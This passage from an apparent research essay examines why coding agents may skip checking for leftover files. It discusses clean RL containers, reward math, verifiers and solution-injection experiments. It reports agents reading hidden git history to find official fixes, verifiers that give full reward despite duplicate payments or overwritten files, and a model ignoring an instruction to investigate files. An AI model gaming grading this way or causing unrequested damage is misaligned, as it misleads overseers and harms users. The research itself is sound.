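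Some of these failures occur because data files disappear or packages change after publication, not because of hidden state on the author's machine. Many people also write notebooks for themselves, whereas the maintainers of a popular framework have good reason to keep its quick-start guide working. The notebook figures are therefore weak evidence of how often official guides fail, but they show that authors are poor at listing what their code needs from their own machines, even when they try.

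### Agents that follow the instructions

Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks in which agents set up a software project, often from its documentation. Success rates vary widely. Bouzenia and Pradel report that the best method tested on EnvBench, one of these benchmarks, configured 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the Java virtual machine projects. An agent called ExecutionAgent set up 33 of 50 projects in five languages, according to *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026), and *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) cites a success rate of 86% for Repo2Run on Python projects.

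The choice of projects probably explains much of the spread in results, since EnvBench focuses on projects that are hard to configure. The benchmarks also define success differently. Current models would presumably do better on all of them. *DeployBench* (2026) attributes the difficulty to version drift and to dependencies that range from Python packages to system libraries and graphics drivers. *SetupX* (2026), which draws 100 projects from EnvBench's Python pool, similarly cites inconsistent packaging and links to non-Python libraries. An installation guide that gives only a short list of commands rarely covers these problems.

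In these failures, the agent does not supply something that is missing, and the benchmarks can hardly measure any other kind. DeployBench describes earlier work in which agents start from Linux sandboxes or build Docker containers, and in one case the container already has graphics drivers installed. None of the descriptions mentions a machine where somebody had already tried to install the same project.

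*APTBench* (2025) tests models during pretraining, before they are trained as agents, and uses installation guides as the source of correct answers. It draws on 489 repositories from recent machine-learning papers. A language model extracted a setup plan, with commands, from each repository's README (its introductory file), and the test treats that plan as correct. The wrong answers in its multiple-choice questions were made by removing steps from the plan, shuffling them, or inserting redundant ones.

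A model might prefer a plan that begins by listing the directory. That plan would be better on a used machine, but in this benchmark it would look like a correct plan with a redundant first step. Nothing suggests that the benchmark contains this exact case, and a test affects training only if developers use it to choose their data. The benchmark also uses GitHub issues for its error-handling questions. Still, anyone who treats READMEs as the correct account of setup also adopts the starting state they assume.

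### Text about machines that went wrong

Installation guides are only part of models' training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, also includes Stack Exchange questions and answers, GitHub issues (where users report bugs) and Ubuntu Linux community chats archived since 2004. People post there because their machines differ from the one a guide was written for. They paste error messages and describe packages they only half removed.

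Model developers also train on records of work in progress. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes 68.6 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data made from 10 million pull requests (proposals to change a project's code). Every pull request starts from existing work, so a model trained on them has examples of projects that aren't empty.

Published figures on training data are incomplete, but they don't support the idea that tutorials far outweigh everything else. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) breaks down the 913 billion tokens used to train the largest model in a family of code models. Pull requests supplied 19.5 billion, issues 11.1 billion, Stack Overflow 10.3 billion, and documentation only 1.6 billion. Issues and Stack Overflow together supplied about 13 times as many tokens as documentation.

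The comparison understates the amount of documentation because it counts READMEs as source code. The developers kept 254 GB of Markdown files, the format of most READMEs, expecting many of them to document code. At roughly four bytes per token, that is more than 60 billion tokens, compared with 41 billion for pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow combined. Nobody has counted how much of the Markdown consists of setup instructions.

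General-purpose models are trained mostly on web pages. In the 6-trillion-token training mixture for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, web pages make up 76.1% and GitHub code 6.89%. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) lists 4.28 trillion tokens of web text and about 20 billion of Stack Exchange, which is less than half a per cent of the web text total. So the balance depends largely on what the web pages contain.

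In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give the best breakdown of web text by topic and format. They trained small classifiers to label pages and applied them to 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They also recorded how each category's share changed under two popular filters that keep only pages judged high-quality.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
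|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Documentation, including READMEs | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Before filtering, the two instructional formats make up 4.2% of the text and the three discussion formats 9.9%. After filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value, instruction makes up 8.3% and discussion 6.2%. With the DCLM filter, instruction makes up 6.7% and discussion 15.3%. A developer's choice of filter could therefore matter more than what people originally wrote. But these shares cover every subject (recipes count as tutorials), and only around 5% of the text is about software, so many of the comments are presumably about other subjects.

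The main weakness of this counterevidence is what it leaves out, not its volume. People who ask for help describe the clutter that broke something and omit the rest, as with reporting bias generally. The filters then remove some of what they do describe. StarCoder 2's developers dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers, and pull requests with "dependency" in the title. The second rule is probably meant to remove automatic updates, but it will also remove pull requests from people fixing version conflicts. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) started with 590.7 million GitHub issues and pull requests and kept the 108.1 million that had drawn some activity after posting. A post about a problem caused by an odd combination of leftovers on one laptop is less likely to get a reply, and so less likely to end up in the training data.

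Helpers in support threads also ask for a minimal example that fails on any machine, ask whether the fault persists after a fresh install, and often advise deleting the folder of installed packages and starting again. A model could learn from such threads both that machines are often in a mess and that the way to fix this is to return to a clean state.

Even whole repositories look cleaner than the directories developers work in. `.gitignore` usually keeps out build output, local settings and `.env` files, and uncommitted changes are never included. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), the largest open collection of source code, holds one snapshot from each of 224 million repositories, without git history. Hugging Face says the training version removes notebook outputs. The release also omits the issues, pull requests and documentation that accompanied StarCoder 2, though developers can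 add those from elsewhere. A model that learned what a project directory looks like from this collection alone would see millions of `.gitignore` files that list `.env`, but it would rarely see an actual `.env` file, and only where someone had published it by mistake.

### When a request reads like a tutorial

The wording of a request may matter much more than the overall mix of training text. The text that follows "Getting started with Django" differs from the text that follows "Django broke after I upgraded". A model could have learned a great deal about cluttered machines but apply it only when the conversation resembles a help forum. A request such as "set up a small web shop with Django and Vite" resembles a tutorial title, so it might lead the model to assume the clean machine that a tutorial starts with. This is a hypothesis, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on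 agents.

In symbols, let *g* stand for the genre that the request suggests. The chance that the agent inspects the directory first is then

*P*(inspect | request) = Σ *P*(*g* | request) · *P*(inspect | *g*, request)

where the sum runs over the genres. Suppose that an inspection comes first in 2% of tutorials and in 60% of help threads. (Both figures are invented.) If the request makes "tutorial" 90% likely and "help thread" 10%, the agent inspects in 7.8% of cases. If the wording brings "tutorial" down to 20%, the figure rises to 48.4%. The model and the machine are the same in both cases. Doubling the number of help threads in the training data would change little if the wording already settled the genre.

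The first step of the hypothesis, that models can recognise a genre, is well supported. Wettig and colleagues' format classifier has only 140 million parameters, yet without using the web address it matched a far larger model's labels on 88.9% of the pages that the larger model labelled with high confidence. StarCoder 2's developers explicitly identified some genres in the training data, with special markers for the start of an issue, a pull request or a notebook. They put Stack Overflow threads in the same format as issues, so discussions of problems were explicitly marked in that model's training data.

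The later steps are less certain. The request reaches the agent inside the harness's much longer prompt, which resembles neither a tutorial nor a forum post. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also have replaced habits learned from web text with others, including habits formed in fresh containers. It may also be reasonable for an agent to react to the wording. People who ask for a new web shop probably start in an empty directory more often than people who report a fault, so a tutorial-like request is evidence about the machine.

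A good experiment would have to rule out that last explanation. Researchers could state in every request that a team has worked in the directory for two years, so that the wording no longer gives much evidence about whether it is empty. They would then ask for the same change in the style of a tutorial's opening, a colleague's message or a plea for help, with several paraphrases of each, all roughly equal in length. Every run would start from the same directory, which would contain an old `.env` file. The main measure would be how often the agent inspects the directory before it first writes anything. In separate runs, the model would predict the directory listing, as in the earlier proposal for measuring a prior.

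If the tutorial style made the agent both less likely to look for a `.env` file and less likely to predict that one existed, the genre would be changing the agent's prior, not just triggering a routine. If neither changed, the hypothesis would be wrong for that agent, though not necessarily for the model it was trained from. Researchers should therefore run the prediction test on the same model before and after its training as an agent. If the effect appeared only before that training, it would mean that guides had shaped the original model's expectations, and that if the agent still assumed a clean machine, this would need another explanation.

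## How reinforcement-learning tasks get their starting state

Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to skip inspection even if pretraining had given it an accurate picture of used machines. It could also undo habits the model learned from installation guides. Which happens depends partly on what is in the containers where agents practise. For terminal tasks, another language model often specifies the contents of those containers.

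### How Endless Terminals builds a machine

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces terminal tasks without human help. A language model first writes a request like one a user might make. Each prompt to the model specifies a random category (such as log analysis), a level of complexity and a scenario, such as a developer organizing files. With the request, the model also writes down the exact file contents, paths and expected results, which the agent never sees.

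The model then writes a set of tests for the starting state and a definition of the container. The tests check that the container has the files, directories, running processes or cloned repositories the task needs. The system builds the container and runs the tests inside it. If they fail, the model gets the output and corrects the definition, for up to three rounds. If there is still no valid container, the system drops the task.

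Next, the model writes the final tests, which check for the requested result, such as a new file with the right contents or a changed setting. The tests must fail in the untouched container, so that an agent can't succeed by doing nothing. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task 16 times, and the system keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. About half of the candidates fail this filter, leaving 3,255 tasks.

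During training, an agent gets up to 16 turns per task and receives a reward of 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they don't. This training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks of the same kind. On TerminalBench 2.0, a harder, human-written benchmark, the rate rose from 2.2% to 3.4%.

This procedure never requires the container to hold anything the task doesn't need. If the task is to summarize three log files in `summary.csv`, the starting tests check that the three logs exist. They don't require last month's `summary.csv`, a half-written script, an old `.env` file or a forgotten server on port 8000. A generated container might have some of these by accident. A task about tidying a directory would presumably come with a messy one, but the agent would know from the request to expect a mess.

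Two of the filters also exclude some tasks with leftovers. The final tests must fail at the start, so no container can begin with the job already finished. The system would also discard a task as unsolvable if a leftover misled o3 in all 16 attempts. o3 solved roughly half of the remaining tasks on every attempt, so anything it neglected to check in those tasks cannot have affected its score.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks look more like competitive programming problems than the messy, underspecified requests that people make. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) examined the containers as well as the requests. They reproduced the procedure and had three language models score 120 of the resulting tasks from 1 to 5. The tasks averaged 1.81 for the richness of the container's contents, where 1 means a single tiny file and 5 means a realistic system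 with real logs and several processes. They averaged 1.12 for how much the agent has to find out for itself, which is close to the level at which the request names the exact tool and file to use.

That audit comes from a rival project, which also wrote the scoring rules. Most of the 120 tasks had failed the reproduction's own validity checks, so they may be worse than the 3,255 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues trained on. Still, one would expect low scores from a procedure that tests only for prerequisites.

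### Clean starts elsewhere

The practice is widespread, including in tasks built from real code. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to fix reported bugs in existing repositories and runs every attempt in a new sandbox. One training run has 126 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so it needs around 64,500 sandboxes. Starting from a stored image makes this practical. In a test on 50 tasks, the median setup time was 1 second with a stored image and 36 seconds when the system had to build the environment first.

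Real repositories come with some git history, but Du and colleagues hide it because agents had sometimes read it to find the official fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. The system now collapses the history into a single commit while the agent works and restores it before grading. This is a sensible defence against cheating, but it also removes the old commits and abandoned branches that an agent would find in a repository in active use.

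Benchmarks follow the same practice. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DDBench*, test agents on 60 historical bugs in distributed systems, programs that run across several cooperating processes or machines. Their setup script deletes every branch and every link to a remote copy, along with any commit that isn't an ancestor of the buggy one. Between runs, a reset command does the following:

- It discards the agent's edits with `git checkout`.
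- It deletes new files and directories with `git clean -fd`.
- It moves the repository back to the buggy commit if the agent has moved it.
- It restores the bug description and the build script, and throws away the agent's container.

The source directory stays in place to save build time. By default, `git clean -fd` doesn't delete files covered by `.gitignore`, so an ignored `.env` file written by one agent could still be there for the next. That would be a rare, accidental case of real leftover state in a benchmark.

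Even a safety test can start clean, as in *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), which measures whether coding agents cause harm. It runs each task in a new container with the repository, its dependencies and any supporting services, and removes the container afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning draws on similar containers. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 32,325 images from GitHub repositories and recorded 50,733 successful agent runs in them for other models to imitate. The images contain real projects, but without the uncommitted clutter of a working directory.

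### Why developers want a clean copy

Developers have good reasons for all this. Du and colleagues score each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, the training signal is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / (sd(*r*) + δ)

where the mean and standard deviation run over all eight attempts and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The comparison is fair only if all eight began in the same place. If the third attempt inherited a broken package from the second, the model would learn to avoid whatever the third attempt happened to do.

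Even rare faults of this kind can affect training. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a training run with a probability of 0.5%. Because each attempt has many steps, about 9% of attempts met a fault, and the model's validation scores visibly changed. In one case, an agent received an artificial out-of-memory error, treated it as a memory problem in the task, and never reached the actual bug. When a command fails halfway, it may be unclear which of its effects took place, and running it again can make things worse. Starting over from a clean copy avoids this problem, although Zhou and colleagues prefer to restore a saved state because it wastes less work.

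Isolation also protects everything outside the container, because an agent in training issues untrusted commands. Without isolation, running `rm -rf` could delete files on a shared disk.

All these reasons call for identical starting states, but not necessarily empty ones. Making eight copies of an image with a two-year-old project directory, an occupied port and somebody's `.env` file is as easy as making eight copies of a bare one. Scores would be just as repeatable, and nothing would carry over between attempts. The obstacle is the work of making convincing clutter and checking that the task is still solvable. Leaving the clutter out is easier, and it doesn't lower any benchmark score if every benchmark leaves it out too.

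### When a check pays

Let *p* be the probability that a default is false, for example that a `.env` file does exist. (In the earlier box problem, *p* was the probability of being right.) Let *L* be the loss if the agent acts on the false default, and *c* the cost of a check that always reveals the truth in time. An agent that never checks loses *pL* on average, and one that always checks loses *c*. Checking therefore pays when

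*pL* > *c*

With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 1%. In a container built only from what the task needs, *p* might be 0.1%. Checking then takes 0.01 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.001, so training that penalizes each turn should remove the habit. On a used machine where *p* is 5%, the same agent skips the check, which saves 0.01 but loses 0.05 on average. These numbers are invented, but the same mismatch arises whenever *c*/*L* lies between the *p* of the training containers and the *p* of the machines where people use the agent.

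A very small penalty for extra turns could be enough to discourage checks, because the formula above divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, and four of them spend one extra turn on a check that finds nothing. Those four get a reward of 1 − *c*, and the others get 1. The mean is 1 − *c*/2 and the standard deviation is *c*/2, so the four attempts with the check score −1 and the other four score +1. As long as *c* is much larger than δ, its size cancels out, so a penalty of 0.01 discourages the check as strongly as a penalty of 0.5.

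A penalty for each turn would matter more as an agent improved. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, all eight attempts got the same reward in 44.7% of task groups during the first pass through the data and in 51.4% during the last. Their reward has no such penalty, so the model learns nothing from these groups. If developers added one, the model would start learning from these groups, about half of the total, but only to use fewer turns.

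Neither Endless Terminals nor LEGO-RL applies such a penalty. With *c* = 0 and *p* near zero, a check makes no difference to the reward, so training doesn't directly encourage or discourage checking, and the habit stays roughly where pretraining and fine-tuning left it. It may still drift. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so that the successes score about +1 and the failures −1. If two of the four attempts that began with `ls -a` succeeded, the average score for beginning that way is zero. If three of them succeeded, training reinforces `ls -a` even though the listing was useless. Over many tasks, a useless check becomes more or less common depending on what it tends to accompany, such as a generally careful style.

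A hard limit on turns also discourages checking, but unevenly. Endless Terminals allows 16 turns, so an agent can check without penalty in a task that takes six commands, but it loses the entire reward if a check pushes a long task past the limit. Long listings also use up the 16,000 tokens allowed for the whole conversation. A model might therefore learn to check in short tasks and skip checks in long ones, which is unfortunate if people have the most to lose in long tasks.

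The inequality leaves out the most common reason for looking around, which is to learn about the task. A directory listing can reveal both an unexpected `.env` file and the source file that contains the bug. If *v* is the value of what the agent learns about the task by looking, then looking is worthwhile when *v* + *pL* > *c*. In a repository with a reported bug, *v* is large, because the agent can't fix code it hasn't found. In an Endless Terminals task whose request gives every path, *v* is small. Training in clean containers could therefore make agents read more code while giving them no reason to run a check whose only purpose is to protect existing files.

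### What happened to checking during training

Several groups have measured something close to how much agents inspect their environment as training goes on. In coding tasks this usually rose, whereas a simple version of the container explanation predicts that it would fall.

Du and colleagues compared 420 attempts from the beginning of a training run with 420 from the end. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes another set of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, reports similar counts.

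| Work | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Du and colleagues | Attempts that reproduce the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Attempts that reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| *CodeMidas* | Read and search calls before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| *CodeMidas* | Different verification commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

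Two other projects offer similar evidence. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared a model's behavior before and after reinforcement learning, using tasks outside its training set. The largest and most consistent changes were increases in exploration, although the trained model made fewer tool calls or finished sooner in 8 of 30 pairs of runs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that attempts grew longer over training when the reward came from tests and shorter when it came from a written rubric.

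LEGO-RL and CodeMidas both found that agents read more before the first edit, and Du and colleagues' agents did so with a new sandbox every time and no history to inspect. These results count against the idea that clean containers simply train agents to stop looking. They fit the extended inequality, because in repository tasks looking nearly always reveals something about the task.

These counts are much weaker evidence about leftover files, because they include any file the agent reads. Nobody separated searches for the buggy function from checks for existing files that a command might destroy. The biggest change in the table is in rereading a file after an edit, which comes too late to protect the file's earlier contents. An agent that overwrites `.env` and then rereads it will see only the `DEBUG=1` it meant to write.

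Models did look less in some other settings. For example, the small model that Ye and colleagues tested in text worlds explored less thoroughly after reinforcement learning on tasks. *Spec-o3* (2026) describes a model that examines the spectra of unusual stars and other celestial objects and can zoom in on parts of each spectrum. It was first trained to imitate experts, who check several regions before deciding. During the first 60 steps of reinforcement learning, it zoomed in less and relied more on the overall view, while its accuracy rose. Between steps 60 and 100, when mostly hard cases remained, zooming briefly recovered. This is roughly what the inequality predicts if *p* is low in the easy cases and higher in the hard ones, although examining spectra is very different from working in a home directory.

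Explicit penalties for tool calls have a clearer effect. *ASTRA* (2026) trained the same model with different rewards for using tools. When the reward depended only on precision, which penalizes wrong or irrelevant tool calls, the number of turns dropped sharply. A check that finds nothing would presumably count as irrelevant. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) cautions that strong penalties early in training can push a model to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help.

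Whether training makes agents inspect their environment more or less seems to depend more on how inspection is rewarded and penalized than on reinforcement learning itself. None of these projects measured whether agents became less likely to check for leftover state, which is the effect the container explanation predicts. The argument that clean containers remove such checks is still an inference, and its strongest form applies only when developers penalize agents for each turn. Companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to do so, since every turn costs money and takes time, but they seldom publish their rewards.

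### A task that pays for looking around

Bradway and colleagues penalize agents for each turn, but their tasks still reward inspection. Unix-ctf is a capture-the-flag game, a format from security competitions in which players search a computer for hidden tokens called flags. Each container has eight flags, and a script hides each one with a different technique, in a directory such as `/home/user/`, `/srv/` or `/tmp/`. One flag may be in the header of an old email, another in a file whose timestamp predates 1970, and another in metadata that a normal listing doesn't show.

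The container is new each time, but the generator can make it look like a server already in use. It can imitate seven kinds of server, including a web server, a database and a developer's machine, with suitable users, settings, invented logs and command histories. This shows that identical copies of a machine that looks used are feasible. Bradway and colleagues made them with templates and a single prepared base image, which they reused for every task.

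An agent earns 15 points for each flag and loses 1 for each turn, up to a limit of 18 turns. Spending a turn to look around is worthwhile if the chance that it leads to a flag is above 1 in 15, or about 7%, ignoring the turns needed to decode and submit the flag. In a container with eight flags, many looks have a better chance than that, so the penalty discourages only the pointless ones.

Training on this game raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B on 225 containers with unfamiliar hiding techniques from 11.6% to 27.6%, and to 43.6% when the model first practised the output format on example transcripts. For one of those techniques, a larger test found that the better-trained model solved 20 of 30 containers, compared with 8 of 30 before training, and needed 5.0 turns on average instead of 10.5. A price on turns is evidently compatible with learning to search, at least when there is something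 to find. (Each version comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily move.)

It is less clear whether such an agent would avoid overwriting the `.env` file. A player knows that the task is to find flags, but an agent setting up a web shop isn't told to look for anything and would have to see a reason to search on its own. The game also doesn't deduct points for damage, so an agent could break the mail server's configuration while getting a flag and still receive full points. Bradway and colleagues tested their models on other security puzzles and shell tasks, but did not test whether the models check what is already there before they write.

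### Tests that see only the requested result

Low *p* is one difficulty, and *L* is the other. In training, *L* is the reward the verifier deducts, and most verifiers deduct nothing for damage that the task didn't mention. If a container did hold an old `.env` file and the agent overwrote it, the web shop would still run, the tests would pass and the reward would be 1.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) demonstrates the gap with AppWorld's simulated everyday apps. The researchers took a correct run that sends payment requests and repeated the last request, so one person received a duplicate request and an extra notification. Both versions passed AppWorld's tests, and three reinforcement-learning methods that compute rewards from these tests would give both the maximum reward. In AppWorld's own baseline results, agents sent the same payment request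 twice in 29 failed runs. This mistake can also be a hidden-state error, since agents tend to repeat a command when they can't tell whether the first one worked.

Terminal tasks have the same gap by design. Wu and colleagues' tests check that the requested effects exist, whatever commands the agent used to produce them. This is useful when a job can be done well in many ways, but it treats careful and destructive methods alike. The detectors in V$^3$AST-Bench cover only the harms that each task specifies. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that the problem is hard to avoid because someone who writes the grading rules before the attempt can't list every way it might go wrong. Its remedy is a separate review of the whole attempt for actions that nobody requested.

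Repository tasks offer some protection. Du and colleagues' verifier requires the bug to be fixed and previously passing tests to still pass, so an agent loses the reward if it breaks working code that those tests cover. The tests don't cover things like a colleague's uncommitted notes.

A verifier can also compare the whole file system with the state left by a reference solution. InterCode-Bash, one of the benchmarks that Bradway and colleagues used, bases part of its score on this comparison. The comparison catches unexpected deletions, but it can also penalize harmless differences such as a cache or a log file. This is presumably one reason why tests for specific results are more popular. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored how a verifier's quality affects what terminal agents learn beyond their test scores.

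Since the loss is a product, raising one factor does nothing while the other is zero. A developer could put an old `.env` file in 5% of training containers, but agents would still have no reason to look for it if the tests didn't check whether it was intact. Leftovers that break the task itself, such as an occupied port or last year's database, can make the final tests fail without any change to the verifier, so *L* is already 1 and only *p* has to rise. Workspaces rebuilt from real runs could raise it. For files that an agent can destroy without failing, the developer would also have to record their contents before each attempt and lower the reward if they had changed.

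## Agents that see unexpected files and ignore them

Putting old files into training containers will teach an agent little if it doesn't react to what it sees. Engländer and colleagues planted solutions to the agents' tasks, a method they call solution injection. This is a good test of whether agents react, since they could hardly find anything more useful. In Terminal-Bench (80 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (reported bugs in real Python projects), the solution was a file in the working directory, usually called `solution.sh`. In AppWorld, it was an extra, documented command.

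They measured seeing the solution and using it separately. Discovery@k is the chance that the solution appears in the output the agent reads in at least one of *k* attempts at a task. Interaction@k is the chance that the agent opens, runs or calls it in at least one of *k* attempts. When *k* is 1, these are the shares of runs in which the agent saw the solution and used it, respectively. Pass@k is the chance that the agent completes the task in at least one of *k* attempts.

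The table shows single attempts by two open models, gpt-oss-120b (at its highest reasoning setting) and GLM-4.7.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Solved, nothing planted | Solved, solution planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
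| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

Engländer and colleagues report that agents, including a model they trained themselves, saw the answer in 79–81% of runs on Terminal-Bench and used it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, the agents saw it in over 90% of runs and used it in under 7%. gpt-oss-120b used it in only 0.5% of AppWorld runs, or three out of 570. Access to the full answer changed the success rate by less than three percentage points on SWE-Bench and AppWorld.

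On Terminal-Bench, the prompt told agents that they must investigate every file they discovered before starting the task, so gpt-oss-120b disobeyed an explicit instruction in more than half of the runs where it saw the file. On AppWorld, nearly all agents saw the extra command because the prompt told them to begin by listing the available commands. The high discovery rate there is therefore not evidence that agents look around without being told to.

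Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

### Suspicion, inability and the file's name

An agent might ignore `solution.sh` because it suspects a trap or considers using it cheating. To test this, Engländer and colleagues took every run in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, and had GLM-4.7 judge the agent's reasoning and actions over the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 found no agent that suspected a trap. In at most 4.9% of these runs, the agent said it preferred to solve the task itself.

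The agents usually didn't mention the solution. On SWE-Bench, both models failed to mention it in over 96% of the runs that the judge read. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention it in 50.0% and mentioned it without following up in 44.6%. In one AppWorld run, it listed "solution" among the available apps, then went straight to the phone app.

The judge, GLM-4.7, could only read what the models wrote, which may leave out some of their reasons. It also judged some of its own runs. But the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct each time. Agents also used the solution more when they reasoned for longer, which deliberate avoidance doesn't easily explain.

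Inability explains even less of this behavior, because gpt-oss-120b found and ran the file in 95.0% of runs when the researchers told it to, and solved 81.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. When they removed the file and put its contents in the task prompt, the model solved 76.3%, compared with 44.5% without any help. It solved only 61.7% when they inserted the same contents into its first reasoning step. The model could evidently follow a solution, but it didn't reliably follow one that appeared in its own reasoning, so failing to notice the file is probably not the only problem.

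The file's name made almost no difference to how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution. On SWE-Bench, it did so in 7.0% of runs when the file was called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` and 8.4% when it was called `SOLUTION.sh`. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution about as often when the file was called `README.md`, a name that agents see constantly. These results give little reason to think that agents would be less likely to ignore an old `.env` file because its name is familiar.

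### Reasoning, instructions and tools

gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 11.1% of Terminal-Bench runs at the low reasoning setting, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. Some of the increase came from seeing the file more often, but among runs in which it saw the file, the share that used it also rose, from about 18% to 37% and then 46%.

Instructions helped as well. With the plainest prompt, the model used the solution in 23.1% of runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and telling it to investigate every file raised it to 37.1%. Success on the unmodified tasks rose from 40.0% to 44.5% across the same prompts, so exploring helped even when no solution had been planted.

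The timing of a reminder seems to matter. A standing instruction to reflect on the output of every command added only about one point to the exploration prompt's result. When the researchers instead asked the model, after it had seen the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use of the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. An ordinary harness can't copy this exactly, because it can't identify the important line of output.

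Giving agents fewer tools also made them use the solution more often, at least on SWE-Bench. With only a command line, gpt-oss-120b used it in 17.4% of runs in one harness and 16.0% in another. Adding a file-editing tool lowered the rates to 11.3% and 8.4%, although the model saw the solution at least as often. Perhaps the editing tool leads the model to follow a practised routine of finding, editing and testing code.

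Engländer and colleagues report that the settings with the most curiosity also gave the best results on unmodified tasks. This pattern holds for the Terminal-Bench prompts but not for the tools. In the second harness, the model solved 5.8% of the unmodified SWE-Bench tasks with the command line alone and 50.8% with the editor.

Investigating an unexpected file can also do harm. In a harder version of the Terminal-Bench test, researchers encrypted the solution and left a hint on how to decrypt it. The model used it in 19.6% of runs and solved 37.9% of the tasks, fewer than the 44.5% it solved when the directory held no solution. Ignoring some unexpected files is therefore sensible, just as checking everything would take too much effort. But the unencrypted `solution.sh` takes only one command to read.

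### The same model with narrow or broad training

Engländer and colleagues also varied the training data, and this comparison comes closest to causal evidence about where the habit comes from. They fine-tuned copies of one model, a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, on different sets of example transcripts. One set consisted of AppWorld tasks, and another covered a wide range of terminal tasks similar to those in Terminal-Bench. The researchers consider the AppWorld set narrow because only 4 of the 80 Terminal-Bench tasks involve the same kind of work.

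The two sets were nearly equal in size (15,841 and 14,005 agent turns, each used twice). The researchers mixed each with the same amount of general tool-use data and trained three copies of the model on each mixture. The table gives averages over the three copies, tested with the solution planted.

| Test | Training data | Saw it, 1 attempt | Used it, 1 attempt | Used it, 10 attempts | Solved, 1 attempt | Solved, 10 attempts |
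|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | AppWorld (narrow) | 98.4% | 3.7% | 26.9% | 44.2% | 66.7% |
| AppWorld | Terminal (broad) | 90.8% | 6.3% | 41.5% | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld (narrow) | 65.2% | 40.8% | 81.7% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal (broad) | 79.7% | 50.3% | 92.9% | 45.1% | 83.3% |

(For the narrow model on AppWorld, the paper's text gives 29.8% instead of 26.9% for use in ten attempts, and 65.8% instead of 66.7% for success. The figures here come from its full results table, where they match the average of the three copies.)

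On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model succeeded more often than the broadly trained one on a single attempt but used the solution less often. Over ten attempts, it was no longer more successful. Engländer and colleagues infer that narrow training reduces the variety of approaches a model tries. The differences in use look reliable, since on both benchmarks every broadly trained copy used the solution more often than every narrowly trained one.

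Dividing use by discovery gives the share of discoveries that led to use, assuming the model saw the solution before every use. On AppWorld, this share was 3.8% for the narrow model and 6.9% for the broad model, so the narrow model ignored the solution more often after seeing it. On Terminal-Bench, the shares were nearly equal, at 62.6% and 63.1%. The narrow model used the solution less there because it found the file less often, although its prompt also required exploration.

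The Terminal-Bench result is more relevant to the default-state assumption, which concerns agents that don't inspect their environment. Training the same model on different transcripts changed how often it saw a file in its working directory, so training data had a measured effect on something close to inspection. The effect may partly reflect unfamiliarity, since the narrow model had been trained on few terminal tasks.

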